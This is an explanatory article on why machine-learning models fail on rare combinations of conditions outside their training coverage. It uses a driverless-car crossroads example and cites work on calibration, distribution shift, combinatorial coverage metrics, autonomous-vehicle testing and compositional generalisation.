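# Out-of-distribution failure in rare compound events, and how to detect it

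## What is a rare compound event, and when is it outside a model's training coverage?

Most current AI systems are machine-learning models, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Such a model usually works well on inputs that resemble its examples and can fail on inputs that don't. An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when the process that produced the examples would never or almost never produce it. A *rare compound event* occurs when several uncommon conditions hold at once, or in close succession, and their combined effect matters. These events can produce OOD inputs that are hard to recognise, because each condition alone may look ordinary.

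In an invented example, a driverless car reaches a crossroads at night in heavy rain. The storm has cut power to the traffic lights, so a police officer is directing traffic by hand, and she is holding up her palm to make the car wait. The car's developers trained its software on five million images. A third show night driving and a fair number show rain. A few hundred show dark traffic lights, and about fifty show an officer directing traffic, nearly all on dry days. No image shows all four conditions together.

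### From examples to a stated probability

Fitting a model to examples means adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters, until its answers come close to the correct ones. Each example pairs an input *x* (an image) with a correct answer *y* (what the car should do). A loss function *L* measures how bad the model's answer *f(x)* is, and the training procedure lowers the average loss over all *n* examples:

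R(f) = (1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the *empirical risk*, the average loss on the training examples, from the *true risk*, the expected loss over all the data the model could receive. With enough examples the two converge, provided that the training data and the data the model receives in use come from the same distribution.

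The cars that gathered the images drove in certain towns, at certain hours and in certain weather, so some scenes were common and others scarce. The resulting probabilities, over inputs and answers together, are the *training distribution*, and the five million images are a finite sample from it. The closed-world assumption is the belief that later inputs will come from the same distribution. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) write in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that most existing models rely on this assumption. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the training data and the data in use.

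The formula also shows why rare scenes have so little influence on training. Fifty images of officers account for one hundred-thousandth of the terms in the sum, so a model could misread all of them and its average loss would barely change. The crossroads scene has no term in the sum, so the model's behavior there depends on what it learned from other scenes.

A classifier, meaning a model that picks one answer from a fixed list, first computes a raw score for each answer. These scores are the *logits*. A function called *softmax* then turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

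pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the car chooses among "treat as an all-way stop", "wait" and "go", and the dark lights push the scores to 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, so the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The car would stop, see a gap and drive on, even though the officer has a palm raised to stop it.

This step uses only the differences between scores. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 therefore give the same three probabilities, although they might reflect much weaker evidence for every answer. The probabilities must also add up to one across the listed answers, so none is left for "none of these".

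A model's *confidence* is the probability it assigns to its own answer, here 93.6%. Whether to trust that number depends on the model's *calibration*, which is how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A model that gives 10,000 answers at 90% confidence is well calibrated on those inputs if 9,000 are right and overconfident if only 7,000 are. But calibration is measured over a collection of inputs, so a model can be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident on a small part of them. Suppose 20 of those 10,000 answers concern junctions with dark lights, and all 20 are wrong. Overall accuracy is still 90% if the model gets 90.2% of the other 9,980 right.

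### Extreme values, new objects and new combinations

In the simplest kind of unfamiliar case, a single measurement lies outside the range of the training examples. A temperature higher than any in the record is one such case, and it can be detected by comparing it with the previous maximum. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which decides what evidence an aircraft maker must provide for a machine-learning component, calls such cases outliers. Its *Concept Paper* defines an outlier as data outside the range of at least one parameter of the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which a component is meant to work.

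Range checks are of little use for an object or class that was absent from the training examples. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a Chinese traffic sign in front of a detector built for the European market. The sign's colours and brightness may be entirely normal, but the correct label is not among those the detector can output.

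A *novel combination* passes both of those checks. In an illustration by Tamang and colleagues, the training images show dogs on grass, and a new image shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. Dogs, coats and dark backgrounds can each be familiar. Similarly, the night, rain, dark lights and hand signals in the crossroads scene all occur in the data, but not together. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than any collection of images, so there will always be some that the collection lacks.

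EASA's closest term is *corner case*, a situation that is rare on each of at least two parameters, whereas an *edge case* is rare on only one. Dark lights together with an officer fit this definition, but novel combinations of common conditions do not. For example, a car may have driven for thousands of hours in deep snow in January and thousands more in beach traffic in August, but never in both together. The agency partly allows for this by letting the permitted range of one parameter depend on the value of another, but someone still has to think of the pair and specify it.

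### How far outside is outside?

The crossroads scene is strictly within the training distribution, because the same cars driving through the same towns would eventually have recorded it. If it turns up on average once in five million images, a sample of five million has a 37% chance (roughly e⁻¹) of missing it, so two teams with identical methods could end up with one such image and none. *Training coverage* is a more practical notion. It means the conditions, and combinations of conditions, that appear in the data often enough for a model to learn from them, and a single image of the scene is hardly enough.

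In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show how gradual the boundary can be. They brightened a small image classifier's test images in steps, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness factor rose from two to four. The first step lowered accuracy by about thirteen points, but the classifier still got four images in five right, so there is no obvious point at which the images left the distribution.

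Geometry does not supply a usable definition of training coverage either. If an input counts as "inside" only when some weighted average of training examples reproduces it, nearly everything is outside. Guérin and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that in spaces with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, even ordinary test images almost never meet this condition. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four kinds of OOD data and argue that using the term loosely may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have made progress on only one kind.

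Engineers who must certify a system can decide what is covered by measuring error, without settling whether an input belongs to the training distribution. EASA's paper describes a tool that sets the spacing between landing aircraft. There are too few data to prove the learned models safe for every combination of inputs, so the designers divide held-out data into subsets by wind, runway, aircraft type, airline and some combinations of these. A subset counts as covered if its error rate is below target and the upper end of the confidence interval is also below target, give or take a small tolerance. Outside the covered subsets, the tool uses a conservative calculation without machine learning.

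The confidence interval lets the test flag rare subsets. Thirty landings without an error are still compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10%, so a rare aircraft type can fail the test with no recorded errors. But the test depends on which subsets people choose to check. A dangerous combination that nobody thought to separate out will go unnoticed in a larger group that passes.

### How conditions combine: the climate typology

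Climate scientists have the best-developed account of how separate conditions combine into one harmful event. In their account, *drivers*, such as a low-pressure system, cause *hazards*, such as floods, which cause *impacts*. They define a compound event as a combination of drivers or hazards that contributes to risk for society or the environment. *The growth in compound weather and climate event research* (Brett, White and colleagues, 2025) still uses much the same definition. Compound events don't have to be rare under this definition. Many are frequent, and a model's training data may include plenty of them.

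Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues (2020), in *A typology of compound climate and weather events*, sort these events into four types:

- In a *preconditioned* event, an earlier state makes a later hazard worse. The north-eastern United States had an unusually warm winter and spring in 2010, so trees came into leaf early. A frost on 9–11 May then damaged the young leaves, and stripped some trees completely.
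- In a *multivariate* event, several drivers or hazards act at about the same place and time. A single low-pressure system can bring heavy rain to a river's catchment and a storm surge to its mouth, so that river and sea flood the coast together.
- A *temporally compounding* event is a succession of hazards in one region, as when repeated bouts of heavy rain within a few weeks made Lake Maggiore flood.
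- A *spatially compounding* event joins hazards in separate but connected places. El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, can bring drought and heat to North America and drought to South Africa and north-eastern Brazil, and maize harvests then fail in all of them.

The storm at the crossroads is mostly multivariate, since it brought the rain and also cut the power. Multiplying the separate frequencies of rain, dark lights and traffic officers would give a wrong estimate of how rare the scene is, because they aren't independent. The storm caused both the rain and the blackout, and police send officers to junctions during blackouts. The other types could also occur on the road. An earlier outage might have drained the signals' backup batteries. The same storm might darken two hundred junctions at once and leave a whole fleet of cars needing help in the same ten minutes.

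A precondition can strongly affect the probability of an extreme outcome. In *Guidelines for Studying Diverse Types of Compound Weather and Climate Events*, Bevacqua, De Michele and colleagues modelled the probability that northern cropland has an extremely poor summer, one in the worst 5% for leaf cover. When the summer was very dry, that probability was about 10% after a normal spring and 30% after an exceptionally sunny spring, which dries out the soil. A model that received only the summer's weather would have identical inputs in both cases.

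In their study of Portugal, deep landslides often followed clusters of moderate rainfall. No single day has to be extreme, so a check that examines one day at a time could classify every input as familiar right up to the landslide. Whether a compound event looks unusual therefore depends on how much time and space the model's input covers.

New combinations can also become possible. Bevacqua and colleagues project that rising mean sea level will cause river and coastal extremes to start coinciding in Perth, Australia. Records from past decades cannot contain many examples of a coincidence that has yet to emerge.

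### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Statisticians classify changes like these by which part of the distribution of inputs, *X*, and correct answers, *Y*, has changed. In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the relation between an input and its correct answer, P(Y|X), stays the same. The standard example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, when pedestrians look different but the correct label is still "pedestrian". In a *semantic shift*, as Yang and colleagues use the term, the distribution of correct answers, P(Y), changes, typically because a new class appears. New classes bring new inputs, so P(X) changes as well.

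Under covariate shift, one of the model's possible outputs is still correct and the model should find it, whereas under semantic shift none is correct and the model should decline to answer. The same scene can be a covariate shift for one part of a car and a semantic shift for another. When a traffic light is unlit and an officer is directing traffic, the component that classifies lights as red, amber or green has no correct answer. The component that chooses between waiting and going does have one, because the officer is signalling which to do.

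Usage varies between authors. Tamang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in P(Y|X). This includes what Hodge and colleagues call *concept shift*, where the inputs look the same but their meaning has changed. If a city decided that flashing amber means "stop first", every image of flashing amber would be as familiar as before, but the old answer would be wrong, and no test of the image alone could reveal the error.

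Most novel combinations fall under covariate shift, since the full scene still determines the right answer. But they can behave like concept shift for a model that learned a shortcut. When an officer overrides a green light, the usual rule still gives the correct action for the full scene, but for a model that in effect uses only the light, the correct response to green has changed.

### Unfamiliar, wrong and uncertain

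A model can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and still fail on a familiar one. In the brightness experiment, the classifier still recognised a picture of a cat at the highest setting, where it failed on most images. But it labelled an unaltered picture of a frog as a ship, and it misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. Hodge and colleagues trace failures in their traffic-sign detector to different causes. A rare European sign may appear in too few images for the model to learn it, which is a gap in the data. The model may also fail to learn a well-represented sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. This is a gap in the model, and more images of the sign would not necessarily close it.

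Uncertainty is also distinct from unfamiliarity. A model can be unsure about a familiar input, such as an ordinary traffic light half hidden by a lorry, and at the crossroads it was 93.6% sure about an unfamiliar one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish OOD detection, which looks for inputs from outside the training distribution, from misclassification detection, which looks for wrong answers on familiar inputs, and from selective classification, which lets a model abstain when its confidence is too low. The methods overlap heavily, and many OOD detectors compute their scores from a classifier's uncertainty or internal features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) reject this practice as misaligned with the task in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

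Guérin and colleagues measured the effect of this difference. They simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every image from outside the training distribution and accepts every image from inside it, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would stop across 27 sets of OOD images and two network designs. In the most favourable case, the OOD images belong to entirely new classes, so the classifier always gets them wrong. Even then, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of all errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. With blurred, brightened or pixelated images, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct answers. The networks were small and are now old, so the percentages will not carry over to current systems. But a perfect OOD detector will still miss errors wherever a model gets familiar inputs wrong, and reject correct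 answers wherever it gets unfamiliar inputs right.

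## How much of the space of combinations can training data cover?

Conditions like those at the crossroads can coincide a thousand times more often than their separate frequencies suggest. Suppose heavy rain, dark traffic lights and an officer in the road each occur in 1% of the scenes a car meets. If they were independent, all three would coincide in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of scenes, or one in a million. In general, though, the joint probability is

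P(A and B and C) = P(A) · P(B | A) · P(C | A and B)

where the bar means "given". If rain makes dark lights 30% likely, and the two together make an officer 50% likely, the result is 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1,500 in a million. Each condition on its own is still as rare as before.

The same dependence makes examples easier to collect, since a million scenes would now contain about 1,500 instead of one. But this helps only if the test cars drive in the weather that links the conditions. A company that keeps its test cars in the garage during storms could collect no examples, while its customers encounter about 1,500 in every million scenes.

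### Extremes that arrive together

Rain and wind vary by degree, so for them it matters whether the extremes of one accompany the extremes of the other. Take the wettest 1% of hours and ask in what share of them the wind is also in its own top 1%. Then repeat with the top 0.1%, the top 0.01% and so on. The value that this share approaches is the coefficient of *tail dependence*:

λ = lim (q → 1) P(Y is above its q-quantile | X is above its q-quantile)

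A variable stays below its q-quantile for a fraction q of the time. If λ is positive, extremes continue to occur together no matter how high the threshold. If λ is zero, joint extremes make up a shrinking share of all extremes as the threshold rises.

A Gaussian model of dependence describes each pair of variables with one correlation coefficient, and its λ is zero for any correlation below 1. With a correlation of 0.7, when one variable is in its top 1% of hours, the other is too about 27% of the time. This share falls to 16% for the top 0.1% and 10% for the top 0.01%. But if the same storms cause both extremes, the real share might stay near 27% even for the rarest hours. The Gaussian model would then be accurate for the top 1% but understate joint extremes in the top 0.01% by a factor of nearly three.

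This is hard to detect in records. Ten years of hourly data contain only about nine hours in the top 0.01%, so we would expect two or three joint extremes if the share held steady and about one if the Gaussian model were right. Those counts are too close to tell the two cases apart with any confidence.

### What an absence proves

If an event has probability p in each trial, n independent trials all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*: after n trials without an occurrence, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. (The thirty error-free landings in EASA's example are a case of it.)

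The crossroads scene could therefore be absent from five million images and still have a true frequency of one in 1.7 million. If each image stands for one junction, a thousand cars that each pass a hundred junctions a day could meet the scene every seventeen days.

The rule is even harder to satisfy in test driving. To show that a car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a developer needs about 300 million miles without one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take almost 14 years. A single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles, and a major software update arguably restarts the count. Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, also put the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles. CCAT (2023), a transport research centre at the University of Michigan that Liu directs, estimates that cars must drive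 hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to meet dangerous situations repeatedly and collect data on them.

Even 300 million miles without a crash would provide little evidence about a particular rare combination of conditions. If three conditions coincide on one mile in a million, only 300 of those miles include all three. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the crash rate in those conditions is still one per 100 miles. If they coincide on 1,500 miles in a million, the cars will have driven 450,000 such miles, and the bound falls to one crash per 150,000 miles. Both bounds are optimistic because miles driven in the same storm aren't independent trials.

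### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng argue that rarity also slows learning itself. A training procedure repeatedly estimates the *gradient*, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters, by averaging over a batch of examples. Their theorem divides the examples into ordinary ones and critical ones, where critical examples occur with probability p. It assumes that the contributions of the ordinary examples cancel out on average, and that each is typically as large as a critical example's contribution. Under these assumptions,

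variance using all examples ≥ (1/p) × variance using critical examples only

Both estimates point in the right direction on average. But when critical events occur once in a million examples, the estimate that uses every example has at least a million times the variance of the other, so noise from ordinary driving obscures the signal.

Liu and Feng describe this as exponential growth in variance because they define rarity as a logarithm, −log₁₀ p. An event ten times rarer brings only ten times the variance. The theorem fits the task they had used the idea for, training simulated vehicles to provoke a car under test, because almost nothing about that task can be learned from ordinary driving. It fits a camera system less well, since the system can learn something about pedestrians in a storm from pictures of pedestrians in sunshine. Liu and Feng say that the assumptions simplify the analysis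 and are not strictly required in practice.

Their figures on imbalance don't depend on the theorem. Methods for rebalancing a data set can usually handle up to a thousand common examples for each rare one, but in safety-critical perception the ratio often exceeds a million to one. The problem also grows as cars become safer, because safer cars produce fewer of the events that could be used to train their successors.

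### Counting the combinations

*Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) cites a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot did not detect the white side of a lorry against a brightly lit sky. White lorries and bright skies are both common. Conventional testing of critical software checks that the tests run every part of the code, but Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, question how much even perfect code coverage reveals about a system's response to rare inputs. The alternative is to count combinations of conditions in the inputs.

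Suppose 20 factors describe a driving scene and each has four possible values. Each of the 190 pairs of factors has 16 combinations of values, for a total of 3,040 two-way combinations. There are 72,960 three-way combinations and about 159 million six-way ones.

These totals look worse than they are, because one image has a value for every factor and so contains 38,760 six-way combinations at once. If all values were equally common and independent, five million images would contain each six-way combination about 1,200 times. The difficulty comes from rare values. Suppose that one value of each factor has a probability of only 1%, still independently of the others:

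| Conditions combined | All combinations | Combinations of rare values only | Expected images of each rare combination, in five million | Share of rare combinations missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,040 | 190 | 500 | practically none |
| 3 | 72,960 | 1,140 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 1,240,320 | 4,845 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 6 | 158,760,960 | 38,760 | 0.000005 | practically all |

Coverage drops sharply from combinations of three rare conditions to combinations of four. Even with ten times as many images, about 61% of four-way combinations would still be missing, down from 95%. Dependence between conditions would make some combinations more common, as it did for rain and dark lights, and others rarer.

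Coverage declines more gradually in test sets for conventional systems. *Coverage examples*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a test set for spacecraft control software that covered 94% of two-way combinations, 83% of three-way, 67% of four-way and 54% of five-way.

### Coverage worked by hand

The *t-way combinatorial coverage* of a data set D is the share of possible combinations of t values that appear in it at least once:

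CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

Here Dₜ is the set of combinations in the data, Uₜ is the set of all possible combinations, and the vertical bars count the members of a set. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, give an example with four animals:

| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | No | Yes | Ocean |
| Wolf | Yes | Yes | Woods |
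| Otter | Yes | Yes | Ocean |
| Owl | No | No | Woods |

Three pairs of factors with four combinations each make 12 two-way combinations. The data contain ten of them, so coverage is 83%. The two missing combinations are an animal with hair that doesn't bear live young and an ocean animal that doesn't bear live young. The platypus is an example of the first, and most fish are examples of the second. A model trained on these four animals could treat hair as proof of live birth, because no example contradicts it.

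The documentation for *CODEX*, a software tool from the Virginia Tech National Security Institute that computes these measures, uses the same four animals but adds desert and arctic to the list of habitats. This makes 20 two-way combinations possible, and the unchanged data contain ten of them, so coverage falls to 50%.

*Set-difference coverage* compares two data sets with each other instead of with every possibility. For training data S and data in use T, it is the share of T's combinations that S lacks:

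SDCCₜ(T \ S) = |Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|

A score of 0 means the training data contain every combination encountered in use, and a score of 1 means they contain none. In the CODEX example, an arctic fox replaces the otter in a second data set. This set has 11 two-way combinations, and two of them (hair in the arctic, live birth in the arctic) are missing from the first set, so the score is 0.18. The first set has ten combinations, and only one (hair in the ocean) is missing from the second.

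Lanus and Freeman apply the measure to aerial and satellite pictures of aircraft in California. A model trained on images from the south of the state did worse in the north, while a model trained in the north did no worse in the south. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) reports that the northern images contained 98% of the south's two-way combinations, while the southern images contained only 88% of the north's. So accuracy fell in the direction where more combinations were missing from the training images. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because with only one pair of regions the match had a 50% chance of occurring by luck.

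### Do a few conditions explain most failures?

No data set will cover all the large combinations, but in conventional software, covering the small ones is mostly enough. NIST found that one or two parameters triggered most failures, with progressively fewer failures needing three or more, and calls this the *interaction rule*. The Engineer's *NIST updates debugging software* reports that interactions of two variables triggered 70% to 95% of failures, and that practically no failure needed more than six.

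Large interactions do occur. NIST's review of 15 years of medical-device recalls found a fault that required four conditions at once. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* lists them: the device had administered a demand dose, 31 days had elapsed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged. A test set that covers every pair of values would probably miss this fault. The rule is also based on diagnosed failures. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff found in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors* that hard-to-reproduce bugs tend to involve more factors, so undiagnosed bugs may well be more complex than diagnosed ones.

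It is less clear that the rule applies to learned models. A conventional program often fails in a branch of code that runs only under a few specific conditions, whereas a neural network's answer can depend a little on every part of its input. Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Degree of Feature Interactions that Determine a Model Prediction*, tested a version of the rule with three kinds of model on three datasets, on incomes, mushrooms and breast cancer. They used SHAP values, which estimate how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, and then looked for the smallest group of features that determined each prediction. A subset of the features was enough to determine most predictions.

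This is weaker than the software finding because it concerns predictions in general, not failures, and rare compound events could easily fall in the minority. One of the three models, logistic regression, adds up a weighted score for each feature, so it has no interactions among the features it receives. The result makes it plausible that covering small combinations catches many of a learned model's failures, but it doesn't justify claiming "practically all".

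### How often must a combination appear?

If a combination of inputs always crashes a conventional program, a test set needs to contain it only once to expose the fault. But a model learns through repetition, so a single training example of a combination may have no noticeable effect. Coverage as defined above is the same whether the training data contains one example of a combination or ten thousand.

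Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), a team from Virginia Tech and NIST, therefore measured how often each combination appears. In a pilot study, they trained several classical machine-learning algorithms on an open-source data set and examined the effect of *skew*, meaning that some combinations are much more frequent than others. They made three observations:

- Performance may rise or fall as the data become more skewed.
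- Methods that rank features by importance do not predict which skews will matter.
- Adding more data may not remove the effect.

The last of these is the least intuitive. One possible reason is that when a developer doubles a data set by collecting more of the same, the number of images of officers doubles too, but their share of the average loss stays just as small. Training therefore gives them no more weight, even though the model has more examples to learn from. A pilot with one data set can't establish how general these findings are, and it doesn't show how many examples are needed to cover a combination safely.

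### Making rare cases on purpose

Developers can simulate rare events instead of waiting for them. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2023) used real traffic data containing dangerous events to train virtual vehicles, which then challenge an automated car on a test track. They report that this makes testing thousands of times faster. Following the reasoning behind the curse of rarity, they discarded the uneventful moments and trained the virtual vehicles only on the critical ones.

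If a simulator makes dangerous events more frequent than they really are, its crash counts must be reweighted to estimate the real crash rate. Suppose it raises an event's frequency from one in a million runs to one in a hundred. Each crash in a run with that event then counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. This technique, *importance sampling*, requires knowing the event's natural frequency, and a simulator that treated rain, dark lights and officers as independent would get that frequency wrong by a factor of 1,500. Liu and Feng add that importance sampling can become extremely inefficient in complex scenarios, and that many existing methods handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

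Simulation can also find failures without estimating how often they happen. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues use *covering arrays*, compact sets of test cases that include every combination of values for any t factors at least once. The number of test cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. Tuncali and colleagues point out that a fault may need more than t conditions, which is why engineers usually add random tests. The paper also uses an automated search for "glancing" cases, in which the simulated car hits something at very low speed. These lie on the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, so a designer can see where a small improvement would have prevented the collision.

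Adding the missing cases to the training data has had mixed results. Lanus and Freeman report that retraining a model with a few images chosen to fill gaps in coverage improved it more than retraining with the same number chosen at random. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in an earlier paper with the same title as the 2024 slides, found that adding 50 or 100 images with uncovered combinations to a random sample of handwritten digits lowered the model's accuracy. Sampling from the wider regions around those images did help. Cody and colleagues suggest that isolated unusual images distort the boundary the model draws between classes, but note that average accuracy may be the wrong measure for training on edge cases.

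### What the list leaves out

All these counts start from a list of factors that somebody wrote. CODEX works on tables, so for images it needs *metadata*, such as the time of day or type of landscape, instead of the pixels. If nobody recorded a condition, it has no column in the table, so a data set can reach 100% coverage without containing an example of it.

The digit experiment shows how much this can matter. Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: which digit it was, whether it had a closed loop, how dense the strokes were, and where it fell in a compressed representation learned by a second network. They did not include rotation as a factor. At 30 degrees, the classifier got 76% of images right when every two-way combination of their factor values appeared in the training data, and 51% when at least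 one was missing, so coverage did help identify harder images. But at 90 degrees, more than two-thirds of the images still counted as covered, and the classifier got only 21% of those right.

The overall set-difference score also gave little warning. The share of the rotated images' combinations that were missing from training stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The reverse score, the share of training combinations missing from the rotated images, rose as accuracy fell. That correlation disappeared when Cody and colleagues left out the second network's factor, the only factor that responded to rotation.

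Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, used this reverse score on six small data sets. The score usually differed between correctly and incorrectly classified examples, but its usefulness varied a lot from one data set to another. Some of the difference would appear even if errors were random, because a few errors contain fewer combinations than many correct answers.

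Someone also has to choose how to divide continuous values into bins. A bin from −5 °C to 5 °C puts wet and icy roads together, so examples of one will count as coverage of the other. Finer bins separate them, but going from four values per factor to eight multiplies the number of three-way combinations by eight. Many of the extra combinations will never occur, and CODEX lets users exclude impossible ones. This also takes judgement, since a combination that looks impossible may just not have happened yet, like the joint river and coastal extremes projected for Perth.

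Researchers can test whether the factors on a list matter. Lanus and Freeman describe an experiment on detecting aircraft in satellite images, in which researchers withheld one combination at a time from training, trained a new model from scratch, and compared its results on test images with and without that combination. Image resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both precision (the share of reported aircraft that were real) and recall (the share of real aircraft that the model found). Season affected only recall, and the camera's maximum viewing angle affected neither. Researchers can use this method to remove useless factors from a list, but not to discover factors missing from the metadata.

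Dola and colleagues derive their factors from a generative model instead of writing a list. They train the model to compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct them, divide the range of each number into intervals, and build a covering array from the intervals. They generate rare test images by restricting the array to the outer, low-probability part of this compressed space. Their method covered about 107 times as many rare combinations as an earlier method that also used a generative model, and found about 111 times as many faults. But the factors still come from the model's training images, so a condition absent from those images is likely to be absent from the tests.

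## Do models do worse when several unfamiliar conditions come together?

On average they do, but the loss ranges from almost nothing to nearly all of a model's accuracy. The size of the loss depends on which combinations the training data lacked and on whether the right answer depends on the combination or only on its parts. Researchers study this by withholding chosen combinations from training and testing models on them. Answering correctly when familiar parts appear in a new combination is called *compositional generalisation*.

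### Adding one shift to another

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, built training sets with one, two or three defects at once. Their simplest data set, dSprites, consists of drawings of squares, ellipses and hearts, and the model has to name the shape. Each drawing also has one of three object colours, three background colours and three sizes, for 81 combinations in all. The test images contain all 81 equally often, while the training images depart from this in up to three ways:

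- In a *spurious correlation*, an irrelevant attribute goes with the answer during training but not in the test. For example, squares are red, ellipses are yellow and hearts are blue, apart from 1% of counterexamples.
- In *low data drift*, some values are much scarcer in training than in the test. There might be only a few red shapes.
- In an *unseen data shift*, a value is missing from training altogether, so that blue shapes appear for the first time in the test.

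Jeon and colleagues combined shifts by applying them to different attributes. For example, object colour might be correlated with shape while one background colour was missing. They tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets, using more than 100,000 models.

Most methods did worse under combined shifts than under single ones, and worse still as the number of shifts grew. But the hardest shift tended to dominate. A spurious correlation alone lowered accuracy more than low data drift and an unseen data shift together, and adding either one to a spurious correlation barely lowered accuracy further. This comparison comes mainly from dSprites and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, because the other data sets had too few suitable images to keep the training sets the same size.

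Simple arithmetic may explain part of the dominance. A model that looks only at colour gets 99% of the correlated training images right. In the test, colour matches shape in only a third of the images, so the model scores 33%, no better than guessing. A missing background colour can't lower that score much further.

The fall in average accuracy also doesn't prove that unfamiliar conditions aggravate each other. Suppose a model gets 90% of ordinary images right and 60% of images with one or more unfamiliar features. If a third of the test images have an unfamiliar object colour, it averages 80%. If a third also have an unfamiliar background, independently of object colour, then five in nine images have at least one unfamiliar feature and the average drops to 73%, even though the model does no worse on images with both than on images with one. To find out whether the combination is harder,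 researchers need to control how much of each test image is unfamiliar.

### Missing pairs and missing triples

Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues at IBM and ETH Zurich tested this with more than 5,000 models in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025). They selected certain values of every attribute and limited how many of them a training image could contain. With a limit of zero, those values never appear in training. With a limit of one, every value appears, but no two of the selected values appear together. With a limit of two, every pair appears, but some triples don't. All the test images exceed the limit. An answer counts as correct only if the model gets every attribute of the image right.

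The results for ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, were as follows on drawn shapes (dSprites), computer-rendered objects (CLEVR) and photographs of objects held by a robot arm (MPI3D):

| What the training images lack | dSprites | CLEVR | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some single values | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Some pairs | 25% | 34% | 45% |
| Some triples, but no pairs | 88% | 56% | 52% |
| Some combinations of four, but no triples | 85% | 81% | 95% |

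The zeros are almost automatic, because nothing in training teaches a classifier to give an answer that was never correct there. The other scores are also stricter than they look. On dSprites, a model would get all four attributes right 25% of the time if it got each one right about 70% of the time, independently of the others.

In conventional software, tests that cover the small combinations catch most faults. The dSprites results fit that pattern, with accuracy rising from 25% to 88% once training covered every pair. On CLEVR, the model was still wrong on 44% of images at that point. Accuracy also does not always rise as the missing combinations get larger. On MPI3D, which has six attributes, it fell back to 56% when training lacked some combinations of five. Camposampiero and colleagues kept about 60% of each data set for training at every step, so the selected values differ between steps,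 and some steps may be harder for reasons other than the size of the missing combination.

Training for up to 240 times as many steps did not solve the problem. Changing the network's design helped more. Camposampiero and colleagues gave each attribute its own first layer, so that errors about colour would not alter the layer used for shape. On CLEVR with missing pairs, this raised the accuracy of ResNet-18, a smaller network, from 25% to 54%, with at most 16% more parameters.

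The two studies seem to disagree about whether *pre-training*, in which a model first learns from a large general collection of images, helps. In the experiments by Jeon and colleagues, pre-training raised the average accuracy of ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, from 57% to 80% across the five data sets where they controlled the shifts. In the IBM and ETH experiments by Camposampiero and colleagues, it lowered the same network's accuracy on dSprites with missing pairs from 21% to 9%. The amount of training data probably explains much of the difference. Jeon and colleagues trained on about 1,100 dSprites images, too few to learn good visual features from scratch, so the features learned in pre-training helped, whereas Camposampiero and colleagues had more than 400,000 images.

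Jeon and colleagues also found that methods which helped with one shift usually helped with the others, even when designed for only one. Simple random distortions of the training images worked better overall than most specialised algorithms. One such method, AutoAugment, raised the average accuracy of ResNet-18 without pre-training from 62% to 70%, while the families of specialised methods averaged between 61% and 65%.

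### More images or more pairings?

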